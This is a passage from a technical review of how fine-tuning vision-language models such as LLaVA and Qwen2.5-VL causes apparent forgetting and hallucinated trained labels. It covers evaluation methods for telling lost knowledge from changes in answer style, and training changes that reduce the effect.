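The model's ability before fine-tuning therefore matters as well as the data. LLaVA started in a worse position than OpenVLA because it often named the wrong class or used the wrong wording, so its answers had to change to fit the records. Because the question was always the same, only the image indicated which class to name.

### The answer as a mixture of tasks

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed a more specific account for text-only language models, often called the task-inference hypothesis. It treats a model's answer as the result of two steps that happen implicitly. The model infers which task the prompt calls for, then performs that task. For a multimodal model, with $t$ ranging over the possible tasks, this gives

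$$p(a \mid v, q) = \sum_t p(t \mid v, q)\; p(a \mid v, q, t)$$

The first factor is the weight of each task, and the second is the model's ability to perform it. Fine-tuning could reduce that ability, or leave it intact and shift weight to the trained task. The hypothesis is that much apparent forgetting comes from this shift in task weights.

Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a guinea pig and asks where the animal comes from. If the model treats this as a factual question, it answers "South America" with a probability of 0.60, and if it treats it as a request to name the animal, it answers "guinea pig" with a probability of 0.90. In this invented example, fine-tuning on image classes leaves both probabilities unchanged and changes only how much weight the model gives each interpretation.

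| | Weight of the factual task | Weight of the naming task | "South America" | "guinea pig" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| After, with a reworded question | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

After fine-tuning, the model still contains the same information about guinea pigs, but it usually gives the wrong kind of answer. The last row shows how a different prompt could help. The odds in favour of naming are now 4 to 1. If the new wording is 40 times as common in factual questions as in naming requests, the odds fall to 1 to 10, and "South America" is again the most likely answer.

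Kotha and colleagues tested this prediction by making prompts less like the fine-tuning data while still asking for the old ability. This recovered abilities that had seemed lost, and Palit and colleagues cite the result as evidence that a model can perform worse without losing knowledge. The formula for a training step predicts a similar recovery, because a prompt unlike the training records should have a less similar hidden state and so receive less of the bonus. The test therefore supports the view that the ability survives, but it doesn't prove that the model represents separate tasks.

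Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for such a representation in text-only models. They gave a model several worked examples of a task and found the ten attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contributed most to its correct answers. They then summed these heads' average outputs to get the task's function vector.

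Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a series of other tasks and intervened in its hidden states. Adding the original function vector for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, raised the score on that test by 7.3 points on average. In another case, subtracting the vector of the most recently trained task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The model learns nothing about HellaSwag from either step, so it must have kept part of the ability. The gain from adding the vector is somewhat inflated, however, because they report the best result from five layers.

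Jiang and colleagues found that after Llama-2-7B had learned a series of classification tasks, it scored 47.4 percent on HellaSwag without examples in the prompt and only 24.2 percent with five. Before training, examples had made hardly any difference. The drop is hard to explain with the simplest version of the hypothesis, under which worked examples should clarify the intended task and counteract a wrong weighting. They suggest that fine-tuning had also distorted how the model infers a task from examples. If so, extra evidence about the task may not help.

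Palit and colleagues show how such a loss of access can arise without any explicit choice between tasks. They built a small network that stores facts as pairs of a subject and an answer. The subject vectors all shared a component, much as LLaVA's records share a question. They then trained the network on new facts whose answers all came from one half of the vocabulary. This pushed the hidden states of the old facts towards that half, and the network stopped recalling old facts with answers in the other half.

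Most of those facts still had the correct answer ranked first among the answers in their own half. When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the weight change that acted on the common component, recall returned almost completely. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary instead, recall declined gradually rather than collapsing suddenly. A dataset with ten class names and one question is close to the case with sudden collapse, because its inputs have much in common and its answers use a tiny part of the vocabulary.

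In its simplest form, the mixture would produce either "airplane" or a digit for the airplane photograph, not both. To explain the actual reply, the task weights would have to change partway through the sentence, just as the bonus for trained labels would.

### Familiar and new images, familiar and new questions

An image can also indicate the task. In most of the 2023 tests, both the image and part of the prompt differed from the training data, so their effects are hard to separate. Li and colleagues varied the image and the prompt independently in a 2026 study of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model with about three billion weights.

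Li and colleagues turned ImageNet photographs into multiple-choice questions. Each record contained the question "What is the class of this image?", four class names and an instruction to answer with a single letter. To make the wrong options plausible, they used CLIP to find the five wrong classes that best matched the photograph, then picked three of them at random. They trained the whole language model for about 80,000 steps, one pass through the data, and left the vision encoder and projector unchanged.

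The tests combined familiar or new images with familiar or new questions. An earlier draft of the study, *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, gives these accuracies in percent, before and after training at a low learning rate:

| | Familiar kinds of image | New kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | 75.29 → 86.72 | 86.80 → 87.87 |
| New questions | 53.35 → 42.95 | 61.82 → 60.31 |

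The familiar question came with either familiar images from ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs of the ImageNet classes, or new images of flowers, car models and assorted objects. The new questions about new images came from MMMU and VMCBench, two general benchmarks.

The new questions about familiar images came from ImageWikiQA, which Zhang and colleagues built from the Wikipedia pages of ImageNet classes. They used GPT-4 to write questions that call the class "this object", and kept only those that GPT-4 could answer when given the class but not otherwise. One example pairs an image of a guinea pig with a question about its native region, with South America, Africa, Asia and Australia as options. Guessing would score 25 percent.

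Accuracy fell substantially only on ImageWikiQA. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 38.0 to 30.6 percent, after fine-tuning it on ImageNet alone. Their model had learned to answer with the class name instead of a letter.

In their text, Li and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 10.40 points, but one of their tables shows a gain of 1.06 points for the same training settings. The earlier draft has the same discrepancy, and no corrected version has appeared. The loss is more likely to be right because it matches the caption of their graph and the accuracy they report in a later test. The table also shows a small gain for LoRA, although the text says LoRA training lowered the score too, so the error may affect more than one entry.

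### The class name as a wrong answer

A drop of ten points could mean that the model had forgotten facts about the objects. To check, Li and colleagues replaced one of the wrong options in each ImageWikiQA question with the name of the object in the image. In the guinea pig question, the options might become South America, Africa, guinea pig and Australia. A model that had only forgotten where guinea pigs come from would have no particular reason to choose "guinea pig", which names the animal rather than a region.

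| Wrong options | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.25 | 42.95 |
| One is the class name | 42.05 | 5.55 |

Adding the new option lowered the untuned model's accuracy by 11.2 points and the fine-tuned model's by 37.4. The fine-tuned model scored 5.55 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it must have favoured a wrong option. Li and colleagues also report that it chose the class name much more often than before.

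The calculation applied to LLaVA's below-chance scores gives a rough estimate of how often the fine-tuned model chose the class name. If the model was guessing whenever it chose one of the other three options, it was right a third of those times, so it chose them for about 17 percent of the questions and the class name for 83 percent. If it still knew some of the answers, it chose the class name even more often. The same calculation suggests that the untuned model chose the class name about a fifth of the time, if its accuracy on the remaining questions was the same as in the ordinary test. The model therefore already tended to name the object before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made this tendency much stronger.

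A preference for the text of the trained answers can't explain this result, because those answers were the letters A to D, and any of them could stand for the class name. Raising the probability of all four letters equally would not favour one option. The model must have learned to prefer a task, which is to find the option that names the object and give its letter. This result is the best evidence that task inference, or something like it, occurs in multimodal models.

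The model still used the question to some extent. With ordinary options, none of which named the object, it scored 42.95 percent on factual questions, well above guessing. The mixture account fits this behaviour because, when no option completes the naming task, that task adds little support for any of them, and the factual task can still determine the answer.

It could also explain why accuracy hardly changed on the new questions about new images. A photograph of a guinea pig resembles the training images and makes the model more likely to do the naming task, while a diagram from a general benchmark doesn't. But Li and colleagues used only one dataset to test new questions about familiar images, and it was also the only one where the class name was among the answer options. A photograph of an unfamiliar flower, with its name among the options, might have misled the model just as often.

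### Why the 2023 failure also appeared on new images

Li and colleagues' results for new images seem to conflict with those from 2023. In the 2023 tests, LLaVA's accuracy collapsed on images unlike those in its fine-tuning data, even when the prompt began with the training question. In Li and colleagues' closest equivalent, which asked the familiar question about new images, accuracy rose slightly.

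The learning rate probably accounts for part of the difference. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B at ten times the learning rate, its accuracy on new questions about new images fell by 33.64 points, compared with 1.51 at the lower rate. So a newer model can also lose performance broadly if training changes it too much. The learning rate used for LLaVA in 2023 is unknown, so we can't tell how much it contributed to that collapse.

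The choice of model seems less important. Li and colleagues repeated the low-rate training with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later version of the model in the 2023 study. Its accuracy rose from 66.44 to 70.05 percent on the familiar question with new images, but fell from 41.45 to 37.73 percent on new questions with new images. That loss was bigger than Qwen2.5-VL-3B's but far smaller than the collapse in the 2023 study. However, LLaVA-1.5's original training differed from that of the July 2023 release, so this comparison doesn't rule out the model as a factor.

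The answer format may matter a great deal. Li and colleagues' model answered with letters in both training and testing, and multiple-choice tests can't reveal a wrong label that the model would give in free text. For example, a model that would call a photograph of a tulip a "vase", an ImageNet class, can only pick a flower when the options are four kinds of flower. Training on letters may also prevent such errors, because the model is never trained to write the class names.

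Li and colleagues did train one model to write free-text answers, on questions about pathology images. Its accuracy fell from 48.44 to 45.00 percent on MMMU and from 75.20 to 74.20 percent on VMCBench. These losses are small, but the multiple-choice format again limited what the model could answer. The pathology data also contained many different questions, which should have made the model less likely to ignore them.

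Free-text tests are less reassuring. When Yi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on dog breeds, it became much worse at naming birds, so the failure on new images can still occur in this model when it has to write the name itself. But Yi and colleagues used different training data and settings from Li and colleagues. To isolate the effect of the answer format, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same images at the same learning rate, one with letters as answers and one with class names, and then give both an open prompt.

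### A model that answered "yes" to everything

A model fine-tuned on fixed questions can also fail to use the image. *InspectVLM* (Wallace, Corley and Lwowski, 2025) fine-tuned Florence-2, a small multimodal model, to inspect wind turbines, solar farms and buildings in drone photographs. One task was to say whether an image showed damage or another anomaly. The questions followed fixed templates, and the only possible answers were "yes" and "no".

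In the first few of ten passes through the data, the model answered "yes" to about 20 to 30 percent of the questions. From the fourth pass on, it answered "yes" to all of them. Wallace and colleagues attribute the collapse to the combination of fixed prompts, few possible answers, an uneven split between the two answers, and repetitive examples. They did not vary these factors separately, so their results don't show which were necessary.

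The constant-question argument explains why the model didn't need to use the question, but not why it always answers "yes". The image still contained evidence about the correct answer, and a model that used it would do better on the training data. Training must have failed in some other way too, perhaps because the damage was often hard to see and the more common answer was easier to learn.

The collapsed version is also unlikely to be the one Wallace and colleagues compared with conventional classifiers. They report that their model found 89.5 percent of the anomalies, but a model that always answered "yes" would have found all of them.

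## How to detect the failure and tell it from other errors

Whether fine-tuning appears to have harmed a model can depend on how its replies are graded. After three epochs of projector-only training on MNIST, LLaVA-7b's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 56.71 to 9.26 percent when GPT-3.5 graded the replies. When Zhai and colleagues instead used CLIP's text encoder to match each reply to the nearest class name, accuracy rose from 68.10 to 80.87 percent.

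For example, GPT-3.5 rejected the reply "The airplane is 8" because it doesn't classify the airplane, but the text encoder can match the reply to the correct class from the word "airplane" alone.

GPT-3.5's lower score therefore indicates how often the model gave a usable answer, so it is more useful to a developer who needs class names. The text encoder's higher score indicates how much the reply reveals about the object, which makes it better for checking whether the model still recognises airplanes.

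The two judges also disagree in other tests. These are accuracies in percent:

| Model | Test images | GPT-3.5 | Nearest class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13b, untuned | CIFAR-10 | 67.67 | 78.62 |
| LLaVA-13b, LoRA on MNIST, three epochs | CIFAR-10 | 38.09 | 77.29 |
| LLaVA-7b, untuned | MNIST | 56.96 | 46.13 |
| LLaVA-7b, LoRA on CIFAR-100, one epoch | MNIST | 0.01 | 9.80 |

In the last row, matching each reply to the nearest class name hides the failure. Matching assigns a reply such as "The object is a(n) butterfly." to one of the ten digits and is right about one time in ten, so the score looks like that of a model guessing among digits. GPT-3.5's score of 0.01 percent is far below chance, so the model can't have been guessing.

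Requiring a minimum similarity would help here. *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (2026) accepts the nearest name only if its similarity to the reply exceeds a threshold, so some replies can remain unmatched. This should exclude "butterfly" from a test on digits, but it would probably still accept "The airplane is 8." The paper's threshold was tuned to maximize agreement with the correct labels. In a test for forgetting, it would be safer to set the threshold on the base model's replies and then keep it fixed.

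The scoring method can also change which kind of prompt seems better. Kisel and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision scored 62.0 percent on ImageNet with an open prompt and nearest-name matching, but 43.4 percent with a closed prompt and exact matching. In earlier work that scored replies by searching them for the class name, open prompts had always done worse.

### When a judge accepts "dog" for a breed

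A lenient judge creates the opposite problem. Zhai and colleagues note that it is hard to say whether "dog" is a correct answer for an African hunting dog. Across the seven dog breeds in their table of replies, the model trained on CIFAR-10 answered "dog" for an average of 93 percent of the photographs. A judge that accepts "dog" would score the model at about 93 percent on these breeds, while one that requires the breed would score it at zero.

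On miniImageNet as a whole, the two scoring methods also give conflicting results for this model, but in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning slightly raised its score with GPT-3.5 as the judge and sharply lowered it with nearest-name matching. The GPT-3.5 scores therefore show no harm from the training, although nearly all the published replies were CIFAR-10 labels.

### Four measures for open-ended answers

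One response is to use several judges at once. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, tested 13 models on ten datasets without giving them a list of classes. They marked each reply $\hat{y}$ against the correct label $y$ in four ways:

- Text inclusion is 1 if the reply contains the label word for word, and 0 otherwise. It rejects "labrador" when the label is "labrador dog", and it accepts "trash can" when the label is "can".
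- Llama inclusion is 1 if the language model Llama 3.2 3B judges that the reply fits the label, and 0 otherwise.
- Semantic similarity is the cosine between the text vectors of the whole reply and the label.
- Concept similarity splits the reply into parts $p$ and takes the best match among them:

$$\mathrm{CS}(y,\hat{y}) = \max_{p \,\in\, \text{split}(\hat{y})} \cos\big(g(p),\, g(y)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the network that turns text into a vector. The reply "The airplane is 8." passes text inclusion for the label "airplane". It should also score high on concept similarity, because one of its parts is the label itself. Of the four measures, only Llama inclusion could reject the reply for failing to classify the airplane.

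However, vague answers can still score high on Llama inclusion. On datasets of car and aircraft models, one version of LLaVA-OneVision had the highest Llama inclusion of the 13 models tested, at 76.7 percent, but a text inclusion of 0.0 and the lowest concept similarity. It probably scored this way because it often wrote little more than "car" or "airplane".

Conti and colleagues combine Llama inclusion with concept similarity to sort answers by correctness and specificity. They use a concept similarity threshold of 0.6, which they call arbitrary. If the correct label is "pug", then "dog" is correct but generic, and "pomeranian" is wrong but specific. Answering "sofa" for a dalmatian is wrong and generic.

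These groups separate vague answers from mistaken ones but don't show where a label came from. Untuned models give vague answers too. Conti and colleagues found that naming the domain in the question, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", turned an average of 12.5 percent of the generic answers into specific ones. A tester can also name the domain when questioning a fine-tuned model. If the model still answers "dog" when asked for the breed, the wording of the question didn't cause the vague answer.

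Researchers also used an image-tagging program to list the other things in each picture. Depending on the model, about 30 to 60 percent of the wrong answers closely matched one of these tags, so many apparent errors were names of a different object in the same picture. A test for hallucinated labels should leave out any photograph that shows an object from the fine-tuning classes, even in the background.

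### The trained-label rate

A more direct measure is to count how often the trained labels appear where they shouldn't. The trained-label rate is the share of replies on some other task that name a trained label. For $N$ replies and a set $T$ of trained labels,

$$\text{trained-label rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1[\text{reply } i \text{ names a label in } T]$$

The figure requires no judgement about whether a reply is correct.

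Zhai and colleagues published a table of replies for ten miniImageNet classes. By a rough calculation, the listed CIFAR-10 labels make up at least 92 percent of the replies for each class and 98 percent on average. This trained-label rate, the share of replies that name a class from the fine-tuning set, describes the behaviour far better than the small rise in accuracy from 14.12 to 17.90 percent.

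A search that counts training labels in the model's answers should match whole words, so that "shipping" doesn't count as "ship", and include obvious synonyms, such as "plane" for "airplane". Digit labels are harder to count because "8" is a proper answer to many questions about quantity. It also helps to count true but broad labels, such as "dog" for a bulldog, separately from false ones.

The rate counts a label only if the model writes it. Token probabilities, which Zhu and colleagues measured for numbers, can reveal a shift too small to change the written answer.

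### A test procedure

A full test compares two models on several kinds of image and question:

1. Give every test to the base model as well, with the same prompts, decoding settings and judge. The result that matters is the difference between the two models.
2. Collect new images of the trained classes, images of related classes, and images that resemble none of them. The last two groups should contain no object with a trained label.
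3. Ask about each image with an open prompt, and again with a closed prompt whose list includes the correct answer but no trained label.
4. Ask questions about the same images that don't call for a class, such as whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors.
5. Keep the full replies, calculate the trained-label rate for each kind of image and question, and make a table of true class against answer.

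The base model is needed as a control because untuned models make similar-looking mistakes, which a tester could easily blame on fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, LLaVA-7b called one airplane a frog and one truck a large airplane. LENS, which was not fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, answered "bird" for an orchid, a dolphin, a mushroom, a girl and a boy.

Newer models also give answers that are not on the list in the prompt. In tests by Kisel and colleagues with 1,000 listed classes, InternVL3.5 did this for 0.9 percent of images, GPT-4o for 5.3 percent, Qwen3-VL for 10.5 percent and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8 percent. The rates were higher for images that showed none of the listed classes, at 16.4 percent for GPT-4o and 42.5 percent for LLaVA-OneVision. The closed prompt should therefore always include a correct answer.

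Words from a closed prompt can also appear in the reply. InstructBLIP described a photograph of an African hunting dog as a dog in front of a forest with a sign that says "walker hound". Walker hound is another miniImageNet class, so the phrase may well have come from the prompt's list. If that list contained trained labels, the tester couldn't tell whether a label in the reply came from the prompt or from fine-tuning. A tester can deliberately include a trained label in a further test, as Li and colleagues did with the class name in their multiple-choice questions.

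Two hundred images per test are enough to detect a large effect. At that sample size, a rate near 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about seven percentage points.

Different faults should leave different patterns in the results:

| Fault | Typical result | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Misread image | The replies answer the question but name the wrong object, and the trained-label rate is no higher than the base model's | Ask about colours and shapes, and test a simple classifier on the vision encoder's features |
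| Wrong answer format | The content is right but a strict judge rejects the wording, as when the model writes a word instead of an option's letter | Show an example of the expected answer in the prompt |
| Ignored question | The model gives the same trained label in reply to different questions about one image | Keep the image and change the question again |
| Lost knowledge | The replies have the right form and address the question, but are wrong with open and closed prompts alike | Ask for the fact without an image, then retrain briefly on part of the old task |

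The table of true class against answer also shows whether the model uses the image. The model isn't using it if every true class receives the same mix of labels, but it is if the mix depends on the true class, as when the model labels airplanes as butterflies and trucks as something else.

Several of these faults can occur together. A wrong format or an ignored question can hide knowledge the model still has, so it makes sense to check for those two before concluding that the knowledge is gone. The retraining check relies on the kind of quick recovery seen in the experiments on spurious forgetting.

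### An invented example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort photographs of apples, pears, lemons and plums. It then tests the model on 200 other photographs, 50 each of tennis balls, light bulbs, aubergines and bicycles. The counts are:

| Question | Base model: correct | Base model: trained label | Fine-tuned: correct | Fine-tuned: trained label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object, open prompt | 172 | 2 | 46 | 148 |
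| Name the object, closed prompt | 190 | 0 | 150 | 44 |
| Indoors or outdoors? | 184 | 0 | 120 | 70 |

With the open prompt, the trained-label rate rises from 1 to 74 percent. Accuracy alone would show only that the model now gets 126 more photographs wrong. The fine-tuned model's replies to the open prompt break down as follows:

| True class | apple | pear | lemon | plum | Correct name | Something else |
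|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 6 | 1 | 38 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Light bulb | 2 | 41 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Aubergine | 1 | 3 | 0 | 42 | 3 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 36 | 3 |

The wrong labels match the object's colour or shape, so the model is still using the image. Bicycles resemble none of the four fruits in the training set, and the model usually names them correctly. A bonus for the trained labels would produce this pattern if it were large enough to overcome a small difference in probability but not a large one.

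The closed prompt recovers 150 correct answers, compared with the 50 expected from guessing among the four names, so the model can still recognise most of the objects.

The question about indoors and outdoors distinguishes a model that ignores it from one that can no longer answer it. The model names a fruit in 70 of 200 replies (35 percent), which means it ignored the question in those replies. Of the other 130 replies, 120 are correct (92 percent), the same rate as the base model's 184 out of 200. If the model could no longer tell indoors from outdoors, it would have got only about 65 of those 130 right by guessing.

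The 130 photographs in this last comparison may have been easier than the 70 where the model named a fruit, so the company should check how the base model did on the same 130 before deciding that no knowledge was lost.

### Superficial and essential forgetting

*SEFE*, a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, tries to measure lost knowledge (essential forgetting) separately from wrong answer styles (superficial forgetting).

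One of its examples is a hallucinated label. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on eight tasks in sequence, including answering questions about text in images and, later, naming ImageNet classes. Afterwards they asked it a question from the text task whose answer was a number. The model replied "Maillot", an ImageNet class, which they count as superficial forgetting.

The eight tasks come from the CoIN benchmark, which scores replies in two ways. One score requires an exact match with the expected answer, and the other uses the language model Qwen1.5-32B to judge whether the reply shows the right knowledge. The second score fails when the reply gives no evidence of what the tested model knows. For example, a model that had just learned to locate objects sometimes answered a multiple-choice question with the coordinates of a box.

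To separate lost knowledge from lost answer style, the researchers rewrote a fifth of each task's training records, keeping the total number the same. The five formats were yes-or-no questions, multiple choice, short answers, brief explanations and detailed explanations. Each task already used one, so its rewritten records used the other four. Because every task then included all five formats, the model should lose less of its earlier style during training, and its remaining errors should reflect lost knowledge more closely.

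The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent after all eight tasks. ScienceQA, the first task, consists of multiple-choice science questions, and the correct answer is the letter of an option.

| Training | ScienceQA | ImageNet | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, original formats | 2.95 | 52.35 | 35.45 |
| Full fine-tuning, varied formats | 74.50 | 65.40 | 52.85 |
| LoRA, original formats | 54.05 | 41.25 | 41.59 |
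| LoRA, varied formats | 74.45 | 39.30 | 47.88 |

The ScienceQA result is the clearest evidence of superficial forgetting. The fully fine-tuned model scored 2.95 percent, far below chance, so it must almost never have answered with a letter. Changing the formats of a fifth of the data raised the score to 74.50 percent.

With the varied formats, LoRA's average loss between learning a task and finishing all eight fell from 28.62 to 20.26 points. The difference of about eight points may not be purely superficial forgetting, because the varied formats changed what the model learned, and *SEFE* acknowledges that they may also have slightly reduced essential forgetting. Some of the remaining 20 points could still come from wrong formats.

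The distinction also fits some hallucinated labels poorly. If an open prompt asks what object is in a picture of an airplane, the answer "butterfly" has the right form but the wrong content, so *SEFE* would count it as a true loss of knowledge. However, a model that still recognises airplanes could give the same answer because of a bias toward the trained labels. A closed prompt that lists "airplane" but not "butterfly" would help distinguish this bias from lost knowledge.

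### Whether confidence gives a warning

Research on CLIP-type models suggests that flagging low-confidence answers may not catch hallucinated labels. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt tuning, a form of fine-tuning that learns only a few vectors placed before each class name and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Across nine such methods and 15 datasets, it reports that the models are typically underconfident on the trained classes and overconfident on new ones.

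A model is overconfident when the probability it assigns to its answers exceeds its accuracy. If it assigns 90 percent to each of its answers on a hundred images and gets 60 right, the gap is 30 points. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the size of this gap over the groups.

Ahamed and colleagues explain the pattern by the angles between the text vectors of the classes. For the most probable class $j$ and the runner-up $k$, with an angle $\theta_{jk}$ between their vectors and a scale factor $\tau$, the probabilities satisfy

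$$\left|\log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right| \le 2\tau\,\sin\frac{\theta_{jk}}{2}$$

Prompt tuning tends to push the class vectors closer together. This lowers the limit on how far the highest class score can exceed the second-highest, which would make the model underconfident on the trained classes. On new classes, the learned vectors move the text vectors away from their original positions, which can inflate the scores of wrong answers. The formula gives only an upper limit on the gap between the top two scores, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. The correlation between the vectors' angles and calibration error across datasets was also weak for the trained classes.

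These models choose from a list of class names that the tester supplies, so an overconfident wrong answer on new classes isn't necessarily a label from the training set. For the same reason, the result doesn't directly apply to a model that writes its own answer.

The idea of a common bonus is a reason to expect the same problem in a text generator. In the earlier airplane example, a bonus of 5 gave the wrong label a probability of 0.75, higher than the 0.60 the base model gave the right one. A bonus of 8 would raise the wrong label's probability above 0.95.

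A tester who uses confidence should look only at the probability of the class name. The fine-tuned model assigns very high probability to the words "The object is a(n)", so averaging over the whole sentence would make every answer look certain.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model may be more informative. The tester can calculate the probability that the base model assigns to the fine-tuned model's reply. A label that is nearly certain under the fine-tuned model but very improbable under the base model is worth checking. This is easy with LoRA, because switching off the added matrices restores the base model. The comparison will also flag correct specialist labels that the base model never learned, so it works best on images from outside the fine-tuning task.

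### Traces in the model's activations

All these tests assume that the tester knows the trained labels, but someone who downloads an undocumented fine-tuned model may not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that one can often work out what a language model was fine-tuned on by comparing its hidden states with those of the base model.

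They gave both models 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they took the hidden state in the middle layer and averaged the difference over the samples:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

They then converted this difference into a list of likely tokens. Depending on the model, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. They also added a multiple of the difference to the model's hidden states while it wrote. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a text about a cake-baking method.

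To measure how useful this was, Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 the results from the differences and had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the general topic for 91 percent of 33 fine-tuned models after at most five exchanges with each. Without the differences, it identified the topic for 39 percent after as many as 50 exchanges. It was worse at identifying details, earning high marks for 30 percent of the models with the differences and 1 percent without them.

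A proposed explanation for the shift $\bar{\delta}$ in the fine-tuned model's hidden states is that when all the training records have something in common, the model can lower its loss by always representing it, whatever the input. In a test on three models, replacing the fine-tuned model's hidden states with the base model's, but only along the direction of $\bar{\delta}$, raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three. On unrelated text, it lowered the loss in two of them, as expected if the shift was harming the model there. In the third, replacing other directions was disruptive too, so the result is hard to interpret.

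The 33 models were all text-only. In a smaller additional test, Minder and colleagues found weaker, only partly detectable traces in multimodal models adapted to particular fields, which had more varied training data. They did not test a model fine-tuned on image labels. These labels are about as uniform as fine-tuning data can be, so the difference between an MNIST-trained LLaVA's hidden states and the base model's would probably show digits even on plain text. This expectation applies mainly to LoRA and full fine-tuning. If only the projector has changed, the language model's hidden states on text without an image are identical to the base model's, and the method would have to use images.

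## Which changes to training prevent it

Each way of preventing these side effects also tests an explanation of why they occur. If training changes the weights more than the task requires, limiting that change should help. If the model ignores the question because every training example has the same one, varying the questions should help, but varying the images should not. If the cause is a shift in the output probabilities, penalizing that shift should help even without a limit on how much the weights change.

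### Smaller changes to the weights

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on multiple-choice questions about ImageNet photographs, varying the learning rate and which part of the model they trained. The table shows the model's accuracy on those questions, in percent, and the change in its accuracy on new questions about new kinds of image, in percentage points.

| Part trained | Learning rate | Trained task | Change on new questions and images |
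|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80.11 | |
| Whole language model | $10^{-5}$ | 91.56 | −33.64 |
| Whole language model | $10^{-6}$ | 91.37 | −1.51 |
| Language model, with LoRA | $10^{-4}$ | 91.08 | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder | $10^{-5}$ | 91.08 | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder | $10^{-6}$ | 90.96 | +0.49 |
| Projector | $10^{-5}$ | 89.68 | −0.26 |
| Projector | $10^{-6}$ | 86.86 | +0.05 |

Reducing the learning rate for the whole language model by a factor of ten prevented nearly all of the damage and lowered the score on the trained task by only 0.19 points. Most of the damage at the higher rate was therefore unnecessary for learning the task.

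The formula for a single training step doesn't predict this, because a smaller learning rate reduces the learning and the side effects in the same proportion. Over many steps, that proportion can change. Once the model answers the training questions correctly, large steps may keep moving the weights in directions that hardly affect those answers, and nothing in the training data reverses the movement. Li and colleagues call the problem over-optimization, but they did not measure these movements.

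The low rate also worked on material much less familiar to the model. Training on a narrow dataset of microscope images of blood cells raised accuracy on that task from 18.15 to 84.34 percent and lowered accuracy on the new questions and images by only 0.63 points.

Even at the low learning rate, the model chose the class name when asked a factual question about a familiar kind of image. A rate that is safe for one model and dataset may also be too high for another. Zhu and colleagues trained the whole language model in LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, between the two in the table, and the model lost 23.3 points on other benchmarks.

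### Why LoRA did so much more harm in 2023

LoRA lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy by about three points, but in 2023 it had eliminated most of LLaVA's accuracy on other datasets. The amount of training can't explain the difference, because Li and colleagues' LoRA run used about 1.28 million examples, more than eight times as many as three passes through CIFAR-10.

LoRA also doesn't guarantee a small change. It limits the rank of the change to each weight matrix, meaning the number of independent directions the change can have, but not its size. In the simplified model of training, the common bonus for the trained labels comes from adding a multiple of one vector, the average hidden state $m$, to each row of the output matrix. That change has rank one, so even the smallest LoRA could represent it, and Li and colleagues used rank 8.

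The answer format is a more likely reason. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had to answer with a letter, and it was right 80 percent of the time before fine-tuning, so it must already have written a letter for most questions. The term that raises all the trained answers together is proportional to $1 - Kp$, where $Kp$ is their total probability, so this term was small from the start. LLaVA had to learn to write a fixed sentence ending in one of a few class names, so the term could be much larger. The multiple-choice tests could also have hidden some of the harm.

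LLaVA's age, the joint training of its projector and its unknown learning rate may also have contributed.

The details of a LoRA run can determine whether a model ends up better or worse than it was before training. Li and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance, in that order. They trained a new pair of LoRA matrices for each subject and merged it into the model before starting the next. The untuned model scored 32.29 percent on remote sensing and 15.59 percent on driving. After all five subjects, their model scored 77.20 and 51.43 percent, while the LoRA run that the benchmark's creators had reported for the same sequence scored 26.75 and 0.79 percent.

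### Mixing in other questions

A low learning rate leaves the training data unchanged, so the question still carries no information about the answer. To change this, Li and colleagues replaced half of the ImageNet examples with examples from another dataset and kept the number of training steps the same. They tried three datasets and tested each model on ImageWikiQA, the factual questions about familiar kinds of image:

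- Flowers102 has new images but the same question about the class. It barely helped.
- OCR-VQA has questions about text in images. It helped more.
- LLaVA-665K has a broad mixture of instructions and questions. It helped most.

One would expect this order if the constant question caused the failure. With more varied images, the model could still learn the answers without using the question, whereas more varied questions made the question useful for predicting the answer.

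The improvement on ImageWikiQA suggests that the model learned to follow the question for both ImageNet images and other images, which the training data did not strictly require. The images in the added datasets differed from those in ImageNet, so the model could also have reduced its training loss by naming the class whenever a photograph looked like ImageNet and using the question only for other images. That shortcut would have failed on ImageWikiQA.

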